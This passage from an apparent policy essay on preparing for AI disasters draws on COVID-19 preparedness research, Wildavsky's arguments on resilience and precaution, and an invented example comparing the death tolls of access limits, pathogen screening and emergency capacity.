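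*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), a study of 177 countries by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators in The Lancet, found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries whose people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. This suggests that a country can have good laboratories and detailed plans and still do badly if people don't follow health advice, though trusting countries may also differ in other ways.

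Ledesma and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. Countries with low scores tend to have younger populations, who are less likely to die of Covid-19, and they often fail to record many of their deaths. When the researchers allowed for both, countries with higher scores generally had lower death rates, so general preparation probably helped. However, the United States still did much worse than expected from its score.

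Britain's experience also shows the danger of preparing for only one version of a foreseeable disaster. Pandemic influenza topped its risk register from 2008 to 2020, and its preparations were too closely tied to that disease. Mengesha and colleagues note that the plans did not allow for people spreading the virus without symptoms, which was central to Covid-19.

The Covid-19 vaccines were a success for the kind of general resources Wildavsky wanted. Researchers had spent decades developing the mRNA technique with cancer and other diseases in mind, and companies quickly adapted it to the new virus. British regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. That was still too late for millions of people, and a fast-moving AI disaster might leave only days to respond.

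### Vague measures and harmful ones

General measures are easy to support because they can mean almost anything. A government could say it had "mobilised its institutions" when it had only held meetings. Each measure therefore needs to be something an inspector can check, such as whether officials can cut off a model within 30 minutes on a Sunday night. Mengesha and colleagues suggest choosing in advance which agency will lead in each type of AI crisis, and checking that it has working contacts at AI companies and foreign regulators. They cite research by the think tank Chatham House, which found that people built such networks only after the crisis had begun in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19.

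A specific precaution can protect against a wide range of hazards. In 1981, an electrical fire in a state office building in Binghamton, New York, spread toxic soot through the whole building and into the streets. According to Short, the sociologist Lee Clarke found that sealed ventilation shafts would have confined the chemicals to one room. The fire code required such seals, but the state had exempted itself. An inspector could have found the unsealed shafts without predicting the toxic soot.

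Other measures help in one scenario and do harm in another. Access limits do this in the invented example, and Boaz Barak worries that real ones could too. Wildavsky found similar cases in older technologies. According to the website Contemporary Thinkers, he argued that if regulators ban a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, manufacturers may replace it with one that nobody knows much about. The precautionary principle allows governments to act against a serious threat before the science is certain. Wildavsky and Wildavsky object that its supporters tend to assume the precaution itself does no damage.

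Anthropic and OpenAI faced this kind of choice over their cryptographic discoveries. They restricted access, which made it harder for criminals to use the weaknesses. But outside experts can't check the findings or advise people which systems to replace first, and a few companies and governments now hold knowledge that might let them read other people's messages. Publishing everything would reverse these effects, and would be much harder to undo than restricting access.

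A government can sometimes reduce the harm without giving up the measure. For instance, it could put an end date on access limits and let courts and independent researchers inspect how the approved organisations use their models. Suppose this oversight lowered the death toll from a seizure of power in the invented example from 14,000 to 10,000, the same as with no measure. The average toll under access limits would fall from 7,250 to 6,250, and their worst case would be no worse than pathogen screening's. Emergency capacity would still have the lowest worst-case toll, at 9,000. A regulator would have another reason to choose it if they doubted that the oversight would last.
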